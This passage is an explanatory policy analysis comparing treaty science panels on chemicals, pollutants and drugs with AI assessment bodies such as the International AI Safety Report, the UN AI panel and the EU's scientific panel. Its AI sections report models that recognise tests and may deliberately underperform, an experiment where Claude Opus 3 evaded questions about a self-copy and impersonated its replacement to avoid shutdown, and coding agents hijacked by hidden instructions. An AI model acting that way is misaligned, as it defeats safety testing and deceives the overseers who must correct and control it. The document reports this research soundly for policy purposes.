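The joint proposal showed that states can limit how much a listing reveals. It described a family of hundreds of billions of molecules and gave two obscure examples, which reveals much less than naming a working agent. Russia's additions name single compounds and so reveal more. However, a broad family entry is harder for laboratories and customs officers to use, and it may restrict some fairly harmless chemicals.

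Secrecy also makes it harder to protect and treat people. Doctors in Salisbury had no verified public guidance on treating a Novichok victim. England's public health agency issued a briefing for emergency departments in July 2018, and the US government published a guide in January 2019. Researchers have since published work on detection and decontamination, which helps laboratories and emergency services but also gives hostile readers more information.

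The argument for secrecy was strongest in the 1990s and weakened once Mirzayanov's book was published. It was never a good reason to keep information from the SAB, whose members sign secrecy agreements. States could have given the board enough confidential data to judge whether the threat was real, then decided how much to publish.

### The 2021 decision on aerosolised drugs

States took a different approach to the dispute over whether police may spray fentanyl and other drugs that act on the central nervous system. Secrecy was less of an obstacle, because hospitals use many of these drugs and companies have studied them for decades.

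The board explained in 2012 why a drug that is safe in a hospital may be deadly in a cloud. Pharmacologists often express a drug's safety margin as a ratio,

$$\frac{LD_{50}}{ED_{50}},$$

where $LD_{50}$ is the dose that kills half of a group of test animals and $ED_{50}$ is the dose that produces the desired effect in half of them. An anaesthetist adjusts the dose for each patient. In a cloud, people near the source inhale far more than people at the edge, and whoever releases it wants everyone to collapse quickly, so the dose has to be high. If the ratio were 10 and some people inhaled ten times as much as others, a dose just large enough to knock out half of the second group could kill about half of the first. Ratios measured in rodents may also be misleading, because species differ greatly in how they react to fentanyl-like drugs.

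In 2012, the board already considered its technical discussion of such drugs "exhaustive" and recommended that the OPCW prepare to investigate their use. The board's chair spoke about them again at an event during the November 2017 conference, according to the OPCW's list of board documents.

States couldn't reach consensus on the understanding against such spraying, so the Conference adopted it by a vote in December 2021. Because the decision interpreted words already in the Convention, its supporters didn't need the amendment procedure in Article XV. Changing the definition of permitted purposes would have required an amendment, which any one of the opponents could have blocked.

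Changing the Schedules would also have been a poor way to solve the problem. Fentanyl, a common anaesthetic, has too many peaceful uses for Schedule 1. States could have put fentanyls in another Schedule, but drug companies would then have faced declarations and perhaps inspections, and governments could still have argued about whether police may spray the drugs. The states that wanted to end the dispute chose to restrict that use, since the dispute was about it rather than the drugs themselves.

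The chosen route has two weaknesses. A government that voted against the understanding may deny that a majority can interpret the treaty on its behalf. And because the drugs remain unlisted, companies and governments don't have to declare how much they make or hold, so the OPCW has no routine way of noticing that a police force is stockpiling them. Without any change to the Schedules, it can still collect reference data and develop methods for finding the drugs in samples after an attack, as the board recommended in 2012.

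## Treaties that give a panel's finding more force

Governments can add a chemical to the Schedules without asking the SAB, and the Montreal Protocol requires only that changes be based on its panels' general assessments. The treaties on persistent pollutants and on drugs are stricter, because experts normally have to review the particular substance and make a recommendation before governments vote on it.

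### The pollutants committee

The Stockholm Convention of 2001 controls persistent organic pollutants, which are toxic chemicals that last for years, build up in living tissue and travel far from their source. Its 186 parties must eliminate the chemicals in Annex A, restrict those in Annex B and reduce releases of the unwanted by-products in Annex C. The annexes originally listed 12 substances.

The Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee reviews candidates for the list. It has 31 members, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 29 September* (2025). Governments nominate them by region, and the Conference of the Parties, which meets about every two years, appoints them. The committee can't choose which chemicals to review, because only a party can propose one. Each proposal then goes through fixed stages. Chlorpyrifos, an insecticide that harms the nervous system,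 is a recent example:

| Stage | Question | Chlorpyrifos |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Does a party want the chemical listed? | The European Union proposed it in 2021 |
| Screening (Annex D) | Does it persist, build up, travel and do harm? | It passed in January 2022 |
| Risk profile (Annex E) | Is the harm far from the source serious enough for global action? | The committee put off a decision in September 2022 and said yes in October 2023 |
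| Risk management evaluation (Annex F) | What would controls cost, and what could replace the chemical? | The committee finished in September 2024 |
| Recommendation | Which annex, and with what exemptions? | Annex A with seven exemptions, September 2024 |
| Conference decision | Do the parties agree? | Annex A with 22 exemptions, May 2025 |

Some of the screening criteria are numerical. A chemical counts as persistent, for example, if it has a half-life of more than two months in water or six months in soil, though the committee can also accept other evidence. Fixed numbers leave less room for a member to reject a chemical for political reasons. The later stages involve more judgement, and the review of chlorpyrifos stalled when some members questioned how severe its effects were. The committee meets once a year, so each postponement delays the decision by a year. Short-chain chlorinated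 paraffins, a group of industrial chemicals, spent ten years under review.

If the committee rejects a proposal at screening, the party that made it can resubmit it. If the committee rejects it again, the party can appeal to the Conference, which may order the review to continue. The committee can therefore delay a listing but has no absolute veto. The Conference tries to reach consensus and, as a last resort, can decide by a three-quarters majority vote.

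A listing takes effect one year after the UN notifies governments of it, except for parties that reject it in writing within that year. The notice for chlorpyrifos, the United Nations' *Amendments to Annex A* (2025), is dated 16 December 2025, so the listing should take effect in mid-December 2026. COLEAD, an association that supports agricultural exporters, gives 9 October in its *Chlorpyrifos addition to the Stockholm Convention*, but the UN notice is more authoritative. On either date, the listing will have taken about five years from proposal to effect, compared with 600 days for the Novichok agents.

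Some parties, including Canada, have also declared that no new listing binds them until they ratify it. The Conference listed the pesticide endosulfan in 2011, but the listing took effect for Canada only in August 2022, according to the Government of Canada (2022).

### How the Conference weakens recommendations

The Conference has listed all 22 pollutants that the committee has recommended, but it does change the terms. When it listed chlorpyrifos, it tripled the number of exemptions without asking the committee to review the new ones, as the campaign group Pesticide Action & Agroecology Network complained in *PAN International at Stockholm* (2025). The exemptions let farmers keep using the insecticide for five years against particular pests on particular crops, and against locusts, cattle ticks and termites in building foundations. India's pesticide manufacturers had campaigned against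 the listing with their government's support, according to AgriBusiness Global's *India*.

Some governments defended the extra exemptions by citing food security and said they had no alternative known to work in their conditions. Committee members disagreed about what had gone wrong. Timo Seppälä of Finland said several countries had looked into their own uses of the chemicals only after the committee made its recommendation. Joswa Aoudou of Cameroon replied, in effect, that the committee had ignored evidence for some of the exemptions. IPEN, a network of groups that campaign against pollution, said governments had added many of the exemptions "just in case".

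All three accounts may be partly right. The committee can't know every use of a common insecticide in 186 countries, so some late requests were probably justified. But if governments can get an exemption at the Conference without showing that they have tried the alternatives, they and their industries have less reason to give the committee evidence in time. The listing still reverses the usual default by making every use illegal unless it has an exemption, and the exemptions expire.

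A stranger case involved UV-328, an additive that protects plastics from sunlight. While the committee was reviewing it, the airline industry said it was already switching to alternatives in sealing tapes and adhesives. The Conference listed UV-328 in 2023, but it was then found in those products. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025), the mistake affected nearly 4,000 planes on order for more than 60 countries. Each plane contained only 8 or 9 grams, or roughly 35 kilograms across all of them.

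In 2025 the Conference reopened the listing for the first time in the treaty's history and allowed these uses until the end of 2030. The 35 kilograms would presumably do little harm, but delegates worried more that other industries would now ignore the committee and ask for exemptions years later, so they wrote into the decision that the case was extraordinary. The committee had no chance to examine the new exemption, and its chair told members afterwards that they had no mandate to discuss it.

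### The drug committee

International drug control also relies on lists. The 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs covers opioids, cocaine and cannabis, and the 1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances covers many stimulants, sedatives and hallucinogens. Each treaty has its own four schedules, which are separate from the chemical weapons Schedules. The World Health Organization (WHO) advises on both treaties' schedules through its Expert Committee on Drug Dependence.

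A government can start a review by notifying the UN about a substance, and the WHO can also start one itself. WHO staff compile a report on the drug's chemistry, its effects on the body, evidence of dependence and abuse, and any medical use. The committee's members, whom the WHO chooses for their expertise, then recommend whether to control the drug and in which schedule. The WHO's Director-General sends the recommendation to the Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a UN body of 53 elected states, which votes on it.

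Under the 1961 convention, the WHO assesses whether a substance's abuse potential and ill effects are similar to those of drugs already listed. This test suits new variants of known drugs. In October 2024 the committee recommended controls on four nitazenes, a family of synthetic opioids, some of which are stronger than fentanyl. The Commission added the four to Schedule I in March 2025. At the same meeting it listed hexahydrocannabinol, a relative of the main intoxicant in cannabis, under the 1971 convention. Shops in several countries had been selling hexahydrocannabinol legally.

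The committee's advice has a different legal effect under each convention. Under the 1961 convention, the Commission can accept or reject a recommendation but can't substitute a different schedule. It decides by a simple majority of those voting, and the decision binds each party once that party is notified. Under the 1971 convention, the WHO's findings are final only on medical and scientific matters. The Commission may also consider economic, social, legal and administrative factors, and may choose another schedule. A change needs the votes of two-thirds of all the Commission's members, or 36 of the 53, and takes effect after 180 days.

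The difference in majorities affected the outcome of a vote on cannabis. In January 2019 the WHO sent the Commission six sets of recommendations on cannabis and related substances. One was to remove cannabis from Schedule IV of the 1961 convention, which is for especially dangerous drugs with little medical value, while keeping it in Schedule I. The Commission postponed the votes twice before holding them in December 2020, when it approved the removal from Schedule IV by 27 votes to 25, with one abstention. Under the 1971 convention's rule, 27 votes would have been nine too few.

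The Commission accepted none of the other recommendations. One would have added a footnote to the 1961 schedules stating that preparations made mainly of cannabidiol, a non-intoxicating compound in cannabis, are not under international control if they contain no more than 0.2 per cent of the intoxicant THC. The Commission rejected it by 43 votes to 6. Several governments that had no wish to control cannabidiol, including the United States, voted against the footnote because they found it unclear. The 1961 convention did not let them propose better wording, as they could have in an ordinary negotiation, so the question stayed unresolved.

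The committee also advises against listing some drugs. In 2014, China asked for international controls on ketamine because people were abusing it. The committee had already advised against this and did so again. Ketamine is an important anaesthetic in poor countries because doctors can use it safely with little equipment, and international controls often make a medicine harder to obtain. The Commission postponed its decision in March 2015, and ketamine is still not on the schedules. Lawyers disagree about whether the 1971 convention allowed the Commission to list it against the WHO's advice.

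### Comparing the panels' powers

| | Who can start a change | Can the panel block it? | Who decides | How a state can opt out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pollutants committee | Any party | Only for a time, as the Conference can overrule it | Conference of all parties | Reject the listing within a year. Some parties are bound only if they ratify |
| WHO drug committee, 1961 convention | Any party or the WHO | Yes, except for temporary controls during a review | Commission of 53 states, by simple majority | It can't, but may ask the UN's Economic and Social Council to review the decision |
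| WHO drug committee, 1971 convention | Any party or the WHO | Disputed | Commission of 53 states, by two-thirds of members | It can refuse some controls in exceptional circumstances, but must apply a minimum. It may also ask for a review |
| TEAP | Any party | No | All parties | It can't for an adjustment. It can decline to ratify an amendment |
| SAB | Any member state | No | All member states, by silence or at the Conference | It can't, though an objection sends the proposal to the Conference |

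Because the committee has a fixed place in the procedure, governments have to deal with its recommendation to list a pollutant that a party has proposed. They can't let the matter drop by failing to make a proposal, as they did for a decade with the Novichok agents.

But the pollutants committee's perfect record is largely due to the rules around it. The Rotterdam Convention, a related treaty on trade in hazardous chemicals, has a similar expert committee but much less success. Listing a chemical under that treaty requires exporters to get the importing country's informed consent, but doesn't ban the chemical. In 2025 its parties listed two chemicals and put off eight. One of the eight was chrysotile asbestos, which six parties still opposed even though the parties had agreed in 2006 that it met the criteria. They also failed to list chlorpyrifos, days after the Stockholm Convention's parties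 had agreed to eliminate it.

The most likely explanation is that a Rotterdam listing needs consensus and binds everyone, so a government that objects has to block it for all. Under the Stockholm Convention, the same government can let the listing go ahead and ask for an exemption or opt out. Brazil's explanation is that the Rotterdam committee bases its recommendations on poor-quality national bans. If the rules are the cause, giving an expert panel more power without giving governments a way out may produce fewer listings.

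As a panel gains power, governments also have more reason to contest its conclusions before they reach a vote. In 2025 the pollutants committee considered brominated dioxins, highly toxic by-products of burning plastic and electronic waste. Up to 4,200 variants are possible in theory, and scientists have tested only a small fraction, so the draft risk profile inferred the toxicity of many from similar chlorinated dioxins that the treaty already lists. Members from India, China and the Maldives said the evidence was too weak. Fifteen others wanted to adopt the profile and collect more data afterwards.

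The committee may vote by a two-thirds majority, and it did vote on endosulfan. This time the Chinese member objected to any vote, and the chair postponed the matter for a year. IPEN's *Chemical review panel delays action* says this puts off global controls until after the 2027 Conference. The objections had some scientific substance, and even an American observer who thought the evidence sufficient for the more heavily brominated variants suggested narrowing the group. But under the Convention, a lack of full certainty shouldn't stop a proposal from proceeding. Governments designate the members, and China's observer raised much the same doubts as its member. This makes it hard to tell a scientific objection from a national one, though it doesn't prove the member was under instructions.

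Fights over membership are harder to link to a panel's power. At the 2025 Conference, two Eastern European parties blocked the region's candidates for the pollutants committee. The rest of the region held its own vote, but Russia disputed it, and the session then lacked a quorum to settle the matter. The cause was probably the wider political conflict in the region rather than the committee's power, because the same two parties also blocked nominations to administrative and compliance bodies with no say over any list. A panel whose members need governments' approval can lose seats over a dispute unrelated to its work.

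The WHO avoids that problem by choosing the drug committee's members itself. This protected the committee's conclusions on cannabis, because governments that disliked them could not easily change who sat on it. But the committee had no control over when governments would act, and those governments delayed the vote for nearly two years.

The power to start a review may do more to close gaps in a control list than the power to block a listing. In 2017 the Stockholm Convention's parties listed decaBDE, a flame retardant used in plastics. Manufacturers increasingly replaced it with a close relative, DBDPE, and the European Union now imports 10,000 to 100,000 tonnes of DBDPE a year, according to National Law Review's *Potential Listing of Flame Retardants DBDPE and TBPH in Stockholm Convention*. The convention's committee couldn't review DBDPE until a government proposed it, which Norway did only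 in 2026. The WHO, by contrast, can put a new drug forward for review as soon as it sees signs of abuse.

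## What the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel can detect

AI has two international scientific assessments, and neither has the WHO's power to start a formal review. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, surveys general-purpose AI and its risks. The UN General Assembly created the newer one, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN panel), in 2025. No international control list for AI exists, so neither can do all of TEAP's job. They might still do the first part, which is to notice harms that existing rules don't cover.

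### Who writes the AI Safety Report

The report's mandate comes from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, where governments wanted a shared scientific account of what the most advanced AI systems could do and the risks they posed. The first full edition appeared in January 2025. Two shorter "Key Updates" followed late that year, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second full edition in February 2026, in time for a summit in India.

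Bengio leads a writing team of more than 30 people, mostly from universities and research institutes. Outside specialists read the early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes to an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by governments and international organisations, to a group of senior researchers, and to reviewers from industry and civil society. The writers decide which comments to accept. Government nominees give "technical feedback only", so no government can veto a sentence.

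The secretariat is smaller and less international. The 2026 edition lists nine secretariat staff at the UK AI Security Institute, a British government body, and five at Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded. The British Crown owns the copyright. Nothing suggests that Britain steers the findings, but the report would struggle without British support.

The 2026 edition is also narrower than the first. It focuses on "emerging risks", those arising from the most capable systems, and drops bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright. Bengio's reasons are that uncertainty is greatest at the frontier and that the UN panel covers the wider range of issues. Neither the report nor the panel recommends policies.

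Both AI panels work quickly by the standards of treaty panels. The February 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report covers evidence published before December 2025, a lag of about two months, compared with about seven months for the ozone treaty's 2026 scientific assessment.

The 2026 list of governments with a nominee on the advisory panel has 29 countries, including China, India and Britain but not the United States or Russia. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) put the count at 30 in November 2025. The American absence probably deprives the report of little expertise, because many of its writers work at American universities and American developers reviewed the draft. It matters more for the response to the findings. The American government is best placed to act on them, because American institutions produced 59 of the 107 notable AI models released in 2025,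 by the UN panel's figures, but it has no nominee who helped to review them.

### The UN panel

Governments promised a scientific panel on AI in the Global Digital Compact, which they adopted at a UN summit in 2024. The General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in Resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025, according to the panel's website. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed 40 experts for three-year terms. They come from all five UN regional groups and serve as individuals, and each has promised not to take instructions from any government. Two are from the United States, two from China and one from Russia, so the panel includes scientists from both of the large states missing from the other list.

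The UN panel's members elected two co-chairs, the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa and Bengio, who also chairs the AI Safety Report. Two other panel members, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, are senior advisers to that report, and the panel cites it repeatedly. This overlap saves effort and helps the two bodies avoid contradicting each other by accident, but it also makes their agreement weak confirmation, because some of the same people have read many of the same papers.

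The panel first met in March 2026 and released its preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. Governments discussed it the following week in Geneva, at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. A fuller annual report is due for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*. In between, the panel may publish thematic briefs whenever it thinks them necessary, and it plans one on child safety. This may be its most useful power for detection, because it can raise a new problem without waiting for a request or the next annual report.

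The resolution confines the panel to non-military matters, so the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) leaves out autonomous weapons and the military aspects of chemical and biological misuse. An AI control list might well include both. Funding is another constraint. The panel's secretariat says the panel could not have done its work without support from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private donor.

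Like the AI Safety Report, the panel aims to inform policy without prescribing it, but this is hard to do. In a passage on chatbots that flatter or manipulate their users, the panel writes that "legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems", which is effectively a recommendation. TEAP also claims to be policy neutral and has the same difficulty.

### AI-generated intimate imagery

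A fair way to judge how well the two bodies detect problems is to check when each body reported a particular problem, on what evidence, and whether governments had already acted. Fake sexual images of real people, made without their consent, are the oldest of the three problems considered here.

The first full AI Safety Report listed sexual deepfakes among the risks of general-purpose AI in early 2025, according to *AI risks include child porn, existential threats* (Icamina, 2025). The UN panel covered them in its first publication, in July 2026. Britain had already made sharing them an offence in its Online Safety Act of 2023, and the Take It Down Act made publishing them a federal crime in the United States in May 2025, more than a year before the UN panel's publication. Lawmakers didn't need scientists to discover the problem, because victims, parents and schools could see it.

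The two bodies had more evidence on how common the images are. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, of whom 2.2 per cent, or about 350, said that someone had made such images of them. They also use a database of AI incidents kept by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in which reports of harmful AI-generated content have risen sharply since 2021. They acknowledge that this evidence is weak. Many victims are reluctant to come forward, and the number of reported incidents can rise simply because journalists take more interest.

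The UN panel concentrates on children. It cites an estimate from UNICEF, the UN children's agency, that 1.2 million children in 11 countries have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes. It also cites the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, whose analysts assessed more than 8,000 AI-generated images and videos of child abuse in 2025. The figures differ so much because the first is an estimate of the number of victims, while the second counts only the material the charity assessed.

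The most useful finding for anyone drafting a control list comes from the November 2025 update, in which Bengio and colleagues reported that modified open-weight image generators, which anyone can download and alter, had become the most common tools for making AI-generated child abuse imagery. In the February edition they added that removing sexual content from a model's training data makes such images harder to produce. A law against sharing the images does not restrict the tools used to make them. These findings suggest that a rule could also cover how developers train image generators before releasing them, although neither body proposes one.

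### Models that recognise tests

Some AI models can detect when they are being tested. A model that behaves well in a test may behave differently in use, much as a factory might cut its emissions on inspection days. Ordinary users are unlikely to notice this, so it is a better test of whether a scientific panel can add something than a problem users could notice themselves.

In May 2025, before either panel raised the issue, Needham, Edkins and colleagues published *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, which the UN panel cites as its source. In the International AI Safety Report of February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests. They warned that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. Marius Hobbhahn, who co-wrote the 2025 paper,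 was among their informal reviewers. In July the UN panel raised the further concern that a model might deliberately do badly in a test of dangerous abilities, either because a person told it to or by its own choice.

The finding therefore took eight or nine months to reach the AI Safety Report and about thirteen months to reach the UN panel. Both delays are short compared with the six years between the rise in CFC-11 emissions and its publication, though the comparison slightly favours the AI bodies because a laboratory result takes less time to establish than an atmospheric trend.

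Bengio and colleagues note that by February 2026 a few jurisdictions had begun to turn developers' voluntary safety practices into legal requirements. Those requirements concern risk management in general. A legal duty to test a model is less reliable if the model can recognise the test, because a dangerous model could then pass every required check. The two bodies usefully told governments about this result from the technical literature and explained which of the usual safeguards it undermined.

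### Agents that exceed their instructions

An AI agent is a system that plans and acts with little supervision, for example by running code or using websites. It exceeds its instructions when it does something its user or developer did not authorise. Deleting files it was only supposed to read would be a minor case.

Bengio and colleagues warn that agents are riskier than chatbots because people have less chance to step in before a mistake does harm. They separately consider "loss of control", the extreme case in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. They judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas. That judgement rests on evidence from before December 2025, and it does not cover every kind of disobedience, since an agent can break into a system it was told to leave alone and still be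 easy to switch off.

One experiment they describe shows how hard such evidence can be to interpret. Researchers told Anthropic's model Claude Opus 3 to defend its goal at all costs, then showed it messages suggesting that its operators would shut it down and replace it. When a supposed manager asked why a copy of the model had turned up on another server, the model gave a vague answer, and in a further exchange it pretended to be its own replacement. This is good evidence that a model can deceive a supervisor, but it doesn't show much about whether models do so unprompted, because telling the model to defend its goal "at all costs" came close to telling it to deceive.

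The UN panel used stronger language five months later. It wrote that there is no scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions, that evidence is growing that they sometimes don't, and that current oversight methods can't manage the problem. However, for models that lie and cheat to avoid shutdown, it cites a 2024 survey of AI deception, which is old for this field. Its newer evidence is on a related weakness, that agents may follow instructions from the wrong person. Attackers got widely used coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84 per cent of attempts by hiding instructions in documents and code that the agents read.

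The EU had already legislated on human oversight before the UN panel addressed it. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The UN panel points out that nobody has yet turned human oversight into a measurable requirement, and that putting a person at the end of a process, or at every step, doesn't automatically improve the result. It suggests using people where uncertainty is high or where software can't check the answer. This is the closest that either body comes to TEAP's work on exemptions, because it explains why a common type of rule may fail to catch the harm.

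Agents also show up the weakness of an annual timetable. According to the UN panel, one study found that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. If that continued for the twelve months between two annual reports, the length would grow by a factor of between

$$2^{12/7} \approx 3.3 \quad \text{and} \quad 2^{12/4} = 8.$$

A finding about what AI agents can't do may be out of date before the next report appears. The UN panel could correct it in a thematic brief, and the AI Safety Report's Key Updates served much the same purpose in 2025.

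### The four steps compared with TEAP

| Step | TEAP | AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Reads production figures that governments must report, industry data and other scientists' measurements | Reads published research, incident databases and what developers disclose | Reads much of the same literature, plus the work of UN agencies |
| Assess | Estimates quantities and emissions, and judges whether substitutes work | Weighs the evidence on risks and on technical safeguards | Weighs the evidence on risks, benefits and kinds of regulation |
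| Transmit | Reports to the treaty's parties and answers their questions | Publishes, and presents its findings at AI summits | Presents an annual report at the Global Dialogue |
| Decide | The parties can change the controls | Each government decides for itself | Each government decides for itself |

The International AI Safety Report, the UN panel and the ozone panel, TEAP, all rely on others to detect problems, but TEAP can draw on compulsory reports and independent measurements of the air. No treaty obliges anyone to give data to either AI body, so neither can detect a problem that a developer has seen but not disclosed.

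The gap is smaller in assessment. The AI Safety Report contains much practical information about what works, which is the kind of question TEAP answers best. It cites a study in which warning labels raised the share of people who correctly identified AI-generated videos from 10.7 to only 21.6 per cent, which would show a legislator that relying on labels alone is a bad idea. Another study found that detection tools do about 50 per cent worse on real deepfakes than on the tests commonly used to rate them. The November update reported that skilled attackers could get past models' safeguards about half the time if they had ten tries.

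These findings do not yet amount to advice on a particular control. Governments could ask TEAP about a specific phase-out date, but they cannot usefully ask an AI body whether developers could comply with a rule by 2028 until someone has drafted the rule. The UN panel's inventory of governance tools may help with the drafting. The panel found more than 40 kinds, from binding laws to company codes of ethics, and concluded that few come with any measure of whether they work in practice. It plans a thematic brief on that subject.

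The UN panel is better placed than the AI Safety Report to pass its findings to governments. According to the United Nations, more than 30 of the panel's 40 members were due to attend the Geneva meeting, and the panel says it is ready to take on new tasks from member states. It could come to answer questions during negotiations, much as TEAP does. The AI Safety Report has the advantage that experts from 29 countries read it in draft and can brief their own governments before it comes out.

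### The case for and against a role in rule-making

There are good reasons to keep both bodies out of rule-making. UN News (2026) describes the UN panel's task as "scientific rather than regulatory", and the panel argues that this should help its findings survive changes of government. A finding with legal consequences would provoke the kind of dispute that stalled the pollutants committee over brominated dioxins. Scientists from the United States, China and Russia may be able to serve on the same body only because it can't impose anything on their countries.

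Experts also find it easier to be quick and honest when their findings have no legal consequences. In a commentary on the preliminary report, Fudan University says the report's main value is the high degree of consensus that experts from different countries reached in a very short time. They might not have reached it in three months if every sentence could have triggered a restriction. The experts also list at some length what they don't know about jobs, productivity and the danger of AI-assisted biological attacks. They would have been less willing to do so if the report could have triggered restrictions, because opponents of a rule would have quoted each admission as grounds for delay.

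Bengio and his colleagues add a scientific reason for caution, the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, the harm may already have happened. How to balance those risks depends on how much a society is prepared to lose, and scientists have no special authority on that.

But a finding addressed to everyone is easy for each government to ignore. At the launch of the preliminary report, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said, "We can no longer say we did not know," according to UN News. He added that what happened next was "up to all of us", which in practice means that no particular government has to act by any particular date. Mila reports that the co-chairs describe the report as a common baseline on which governments everywhere can draw. Governments can also choose not to use it.

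Governments did not act on the SAB's 2012 warning about Novichoks until after the Salisbury attack, and the UN panel's warning about models that recognise when they are being tested is just as easy to overlook. It is the fifth of six items in a list of measurement problems, in a report that also covers crop forecasts, teacher training and neglected languages. The executive summary mentions it in half a sentence, and a busy official could read the whole summary without realising that the warning casts doubt on the safety tests governments increasingly rely on.

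Both cases suggest that the main problem is that nobody is obliged to respond to the panels, more than that the panels lack power. TEAP is also advisory, but the ozone treaty obliges governments to review their controls. Governments could accept a similar duty for AI without giving the scientists any new authority, for example by agreeing to answer the UN panel's main findings in writing before each Global Dialogue. A written answer would not close a gap, and a reluctant government could still ask for more evidence, as the ozone treaty's parties did for years over n-propyl bromide. But the government would have to say which finding it doubted and why, and the panel could then look for the missing evidence.

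## How the EU's AI panel can trigger action

The EU's AI Act already requires officials to respond to a panel of AI scientists. This scientific panel can send the European Commission's AI Office a qualified alert, which is a formal warning about a particular model, and the office then has two weeks to decide whether to act. The duty is limited because the office may decide to do nothing, but governments have no comparable duty towards the AI Safety Report or the UN panel.

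### The panel and its tasks

Article 68 of the AI Act provides for the panel, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out how it works. The European Commission took applications from June to September 2025 and announced its choices on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). It appointed 60 experts, the most the regulation allows.

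Members serve renewable two-year terms as individuals. The Commission must try to include at least one national of each EU country and each other country in the European Economic Area (EEA), but no more than three from any one country. At least four-fifths of the members must come from these countries. According to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page, 11 of the 60 members come from elsewhere, one below the limit of 12. They include Yoshua Bengio, who has a role in all three AI bodies. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Ireland as chair and Nicolas Moës of Belgium as vice-chair.

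The panel advises the AI Office on how to test general-purpose models and which ones need extra rules, and it can help national authorities that ask for support. For tasks like these, the Commission chooses a lead member, the rapporteur, and two contributors, and pays them if the AI Office requested the work. Members can also start preparing a warning without a request. The regulation provides no fee for work they begin themselves, which slightly discourages them because they would have to collect enough evidence to persuade about 30 colleagues.

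### What a qualified alert requires

The European Commission's *Article 90* page gives two grounds for an alert. The panel must have "reason to suspect" either that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or that it meets the conditions for a model "with systemic risk". The Act uses this category for the most capable models, whose failures or misuse could cause large-scale harm, and places extra duties on their developers.

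Suspicion is a fairly low standard, so the EU's panel could send an alert on much less than the peer-reviewed evidence the SAB wanted on Novichoks in 2012. The alert must name a contact at the company, describe the facts and explain the panel's reasons, but it doesn't have to propose a remedy.

At least half the members, plus one, must vote for an alert. With 60 members that means 31 votes, however many people take part, so an absence or abstention has the same effect as a vote against. This is still easier than reaching the consensus that TEAP and the SAB need for their reports, because a single member can't block an alert.

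The AI Office then handles it as follows:

1. It checks whether the alert is complete and may ask for more information. The two weeks start only when it has a complete alert.
2. It decides whether to use its powers over the developer. If it decides not to, it closes the alert.
3. If it does decide to act, it first informs the AI Board, which represents the member states. The panel's secretariat then appoints a rapporteur and two contributors from the panel to advise the Commission on the measures.

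The AI Act is ambiguous about what must follow an alert. The AI Office must evaluate the alert and make a decision, but nothing obliges it to investigate the model. Article 90 provides only that the Commission "may" use its powers. The Act's introductory recitals make an investigation sound automatic, describing alerts that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations" (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 163*), but articles outrank recitals.

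The regulation also doesn't require the AI Office to explain why it closed an alert. This looks like an oversight, because the office must give reasons when it refuses the panel's requests for information. The secretariat must publish the panel's "opinions or recommendations", except for confidential material, but it is unclear whether an alert counts as one, so the public might never learn of it. The AI Office could therefore reject a well-founded warning privately and without explanation. A short amendment requiring a reasoned reply, published where possible, would make alerts harder to ignore without giving the panel any power over the outcome.

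### What the Commission can do next

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for the most advanced models. It can demand information from a developer and access to a model for testing. It may appoint members of the panel to do the testing. If an evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can request measures to reduce that risk, according to RGPD's *Article 93 Power to request measures*. It can also restrict a model's sale or have the developer withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

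The AI Office would probably start by holding technical discussions with the developer, which the European Commission describes as its "first tool of choice". The Commission reserves its formal powers for cases where those discussions are not enough. This is often sensible, because a developer may fix a problem sooner if it isn't preparing for a legal fight. The office also has limited staff, and fewer than a third of them work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. If an alert raised a difficult technical question, this rather small team would have two weeks to reach a view.

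The panel may need company data before it can decide whether an alert is justified, but it can't demand this from a developer directly. A rapporteur backed by a third of the members (20 people) can ask the Commission to request it. The rapporteur must show that the task would be impossible without the data and that the request is no broader than necessary. The AI Office then weighs the request against the company's trade secrets, again within two weeks.

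If the company supplies the data, only the rapporteur and the contributors may see it. An alert needs 31 votes, so at least 28 of its supporters might not have seen the most important evidence. The regulation doesn't specify how the three who had seen it could share enough to convince the others. An alert would be easiest to pass when most of the evidence is already public.

### A model that stays below the threshold

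The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training exceeds 10^25 operations. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, this total is cumulative, so later rounds of training count too. The threshold can still miss some systemic risks.

Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^24 operations for the main training run, then another 2 × 10^24 to train the model on hard problems in mathematics and programming. The total is

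$$6 \times 10^{24} + 2 \times 10^{24} = 8 \times 10^{24},$$

which is 20 per cent below the threshold. If the second round had taken 5 × 10^24 operations, the total would have been 1.1 × 10^25. The developer would then have had to notify the Commission within two weeks, and nobody would have needed an alert.

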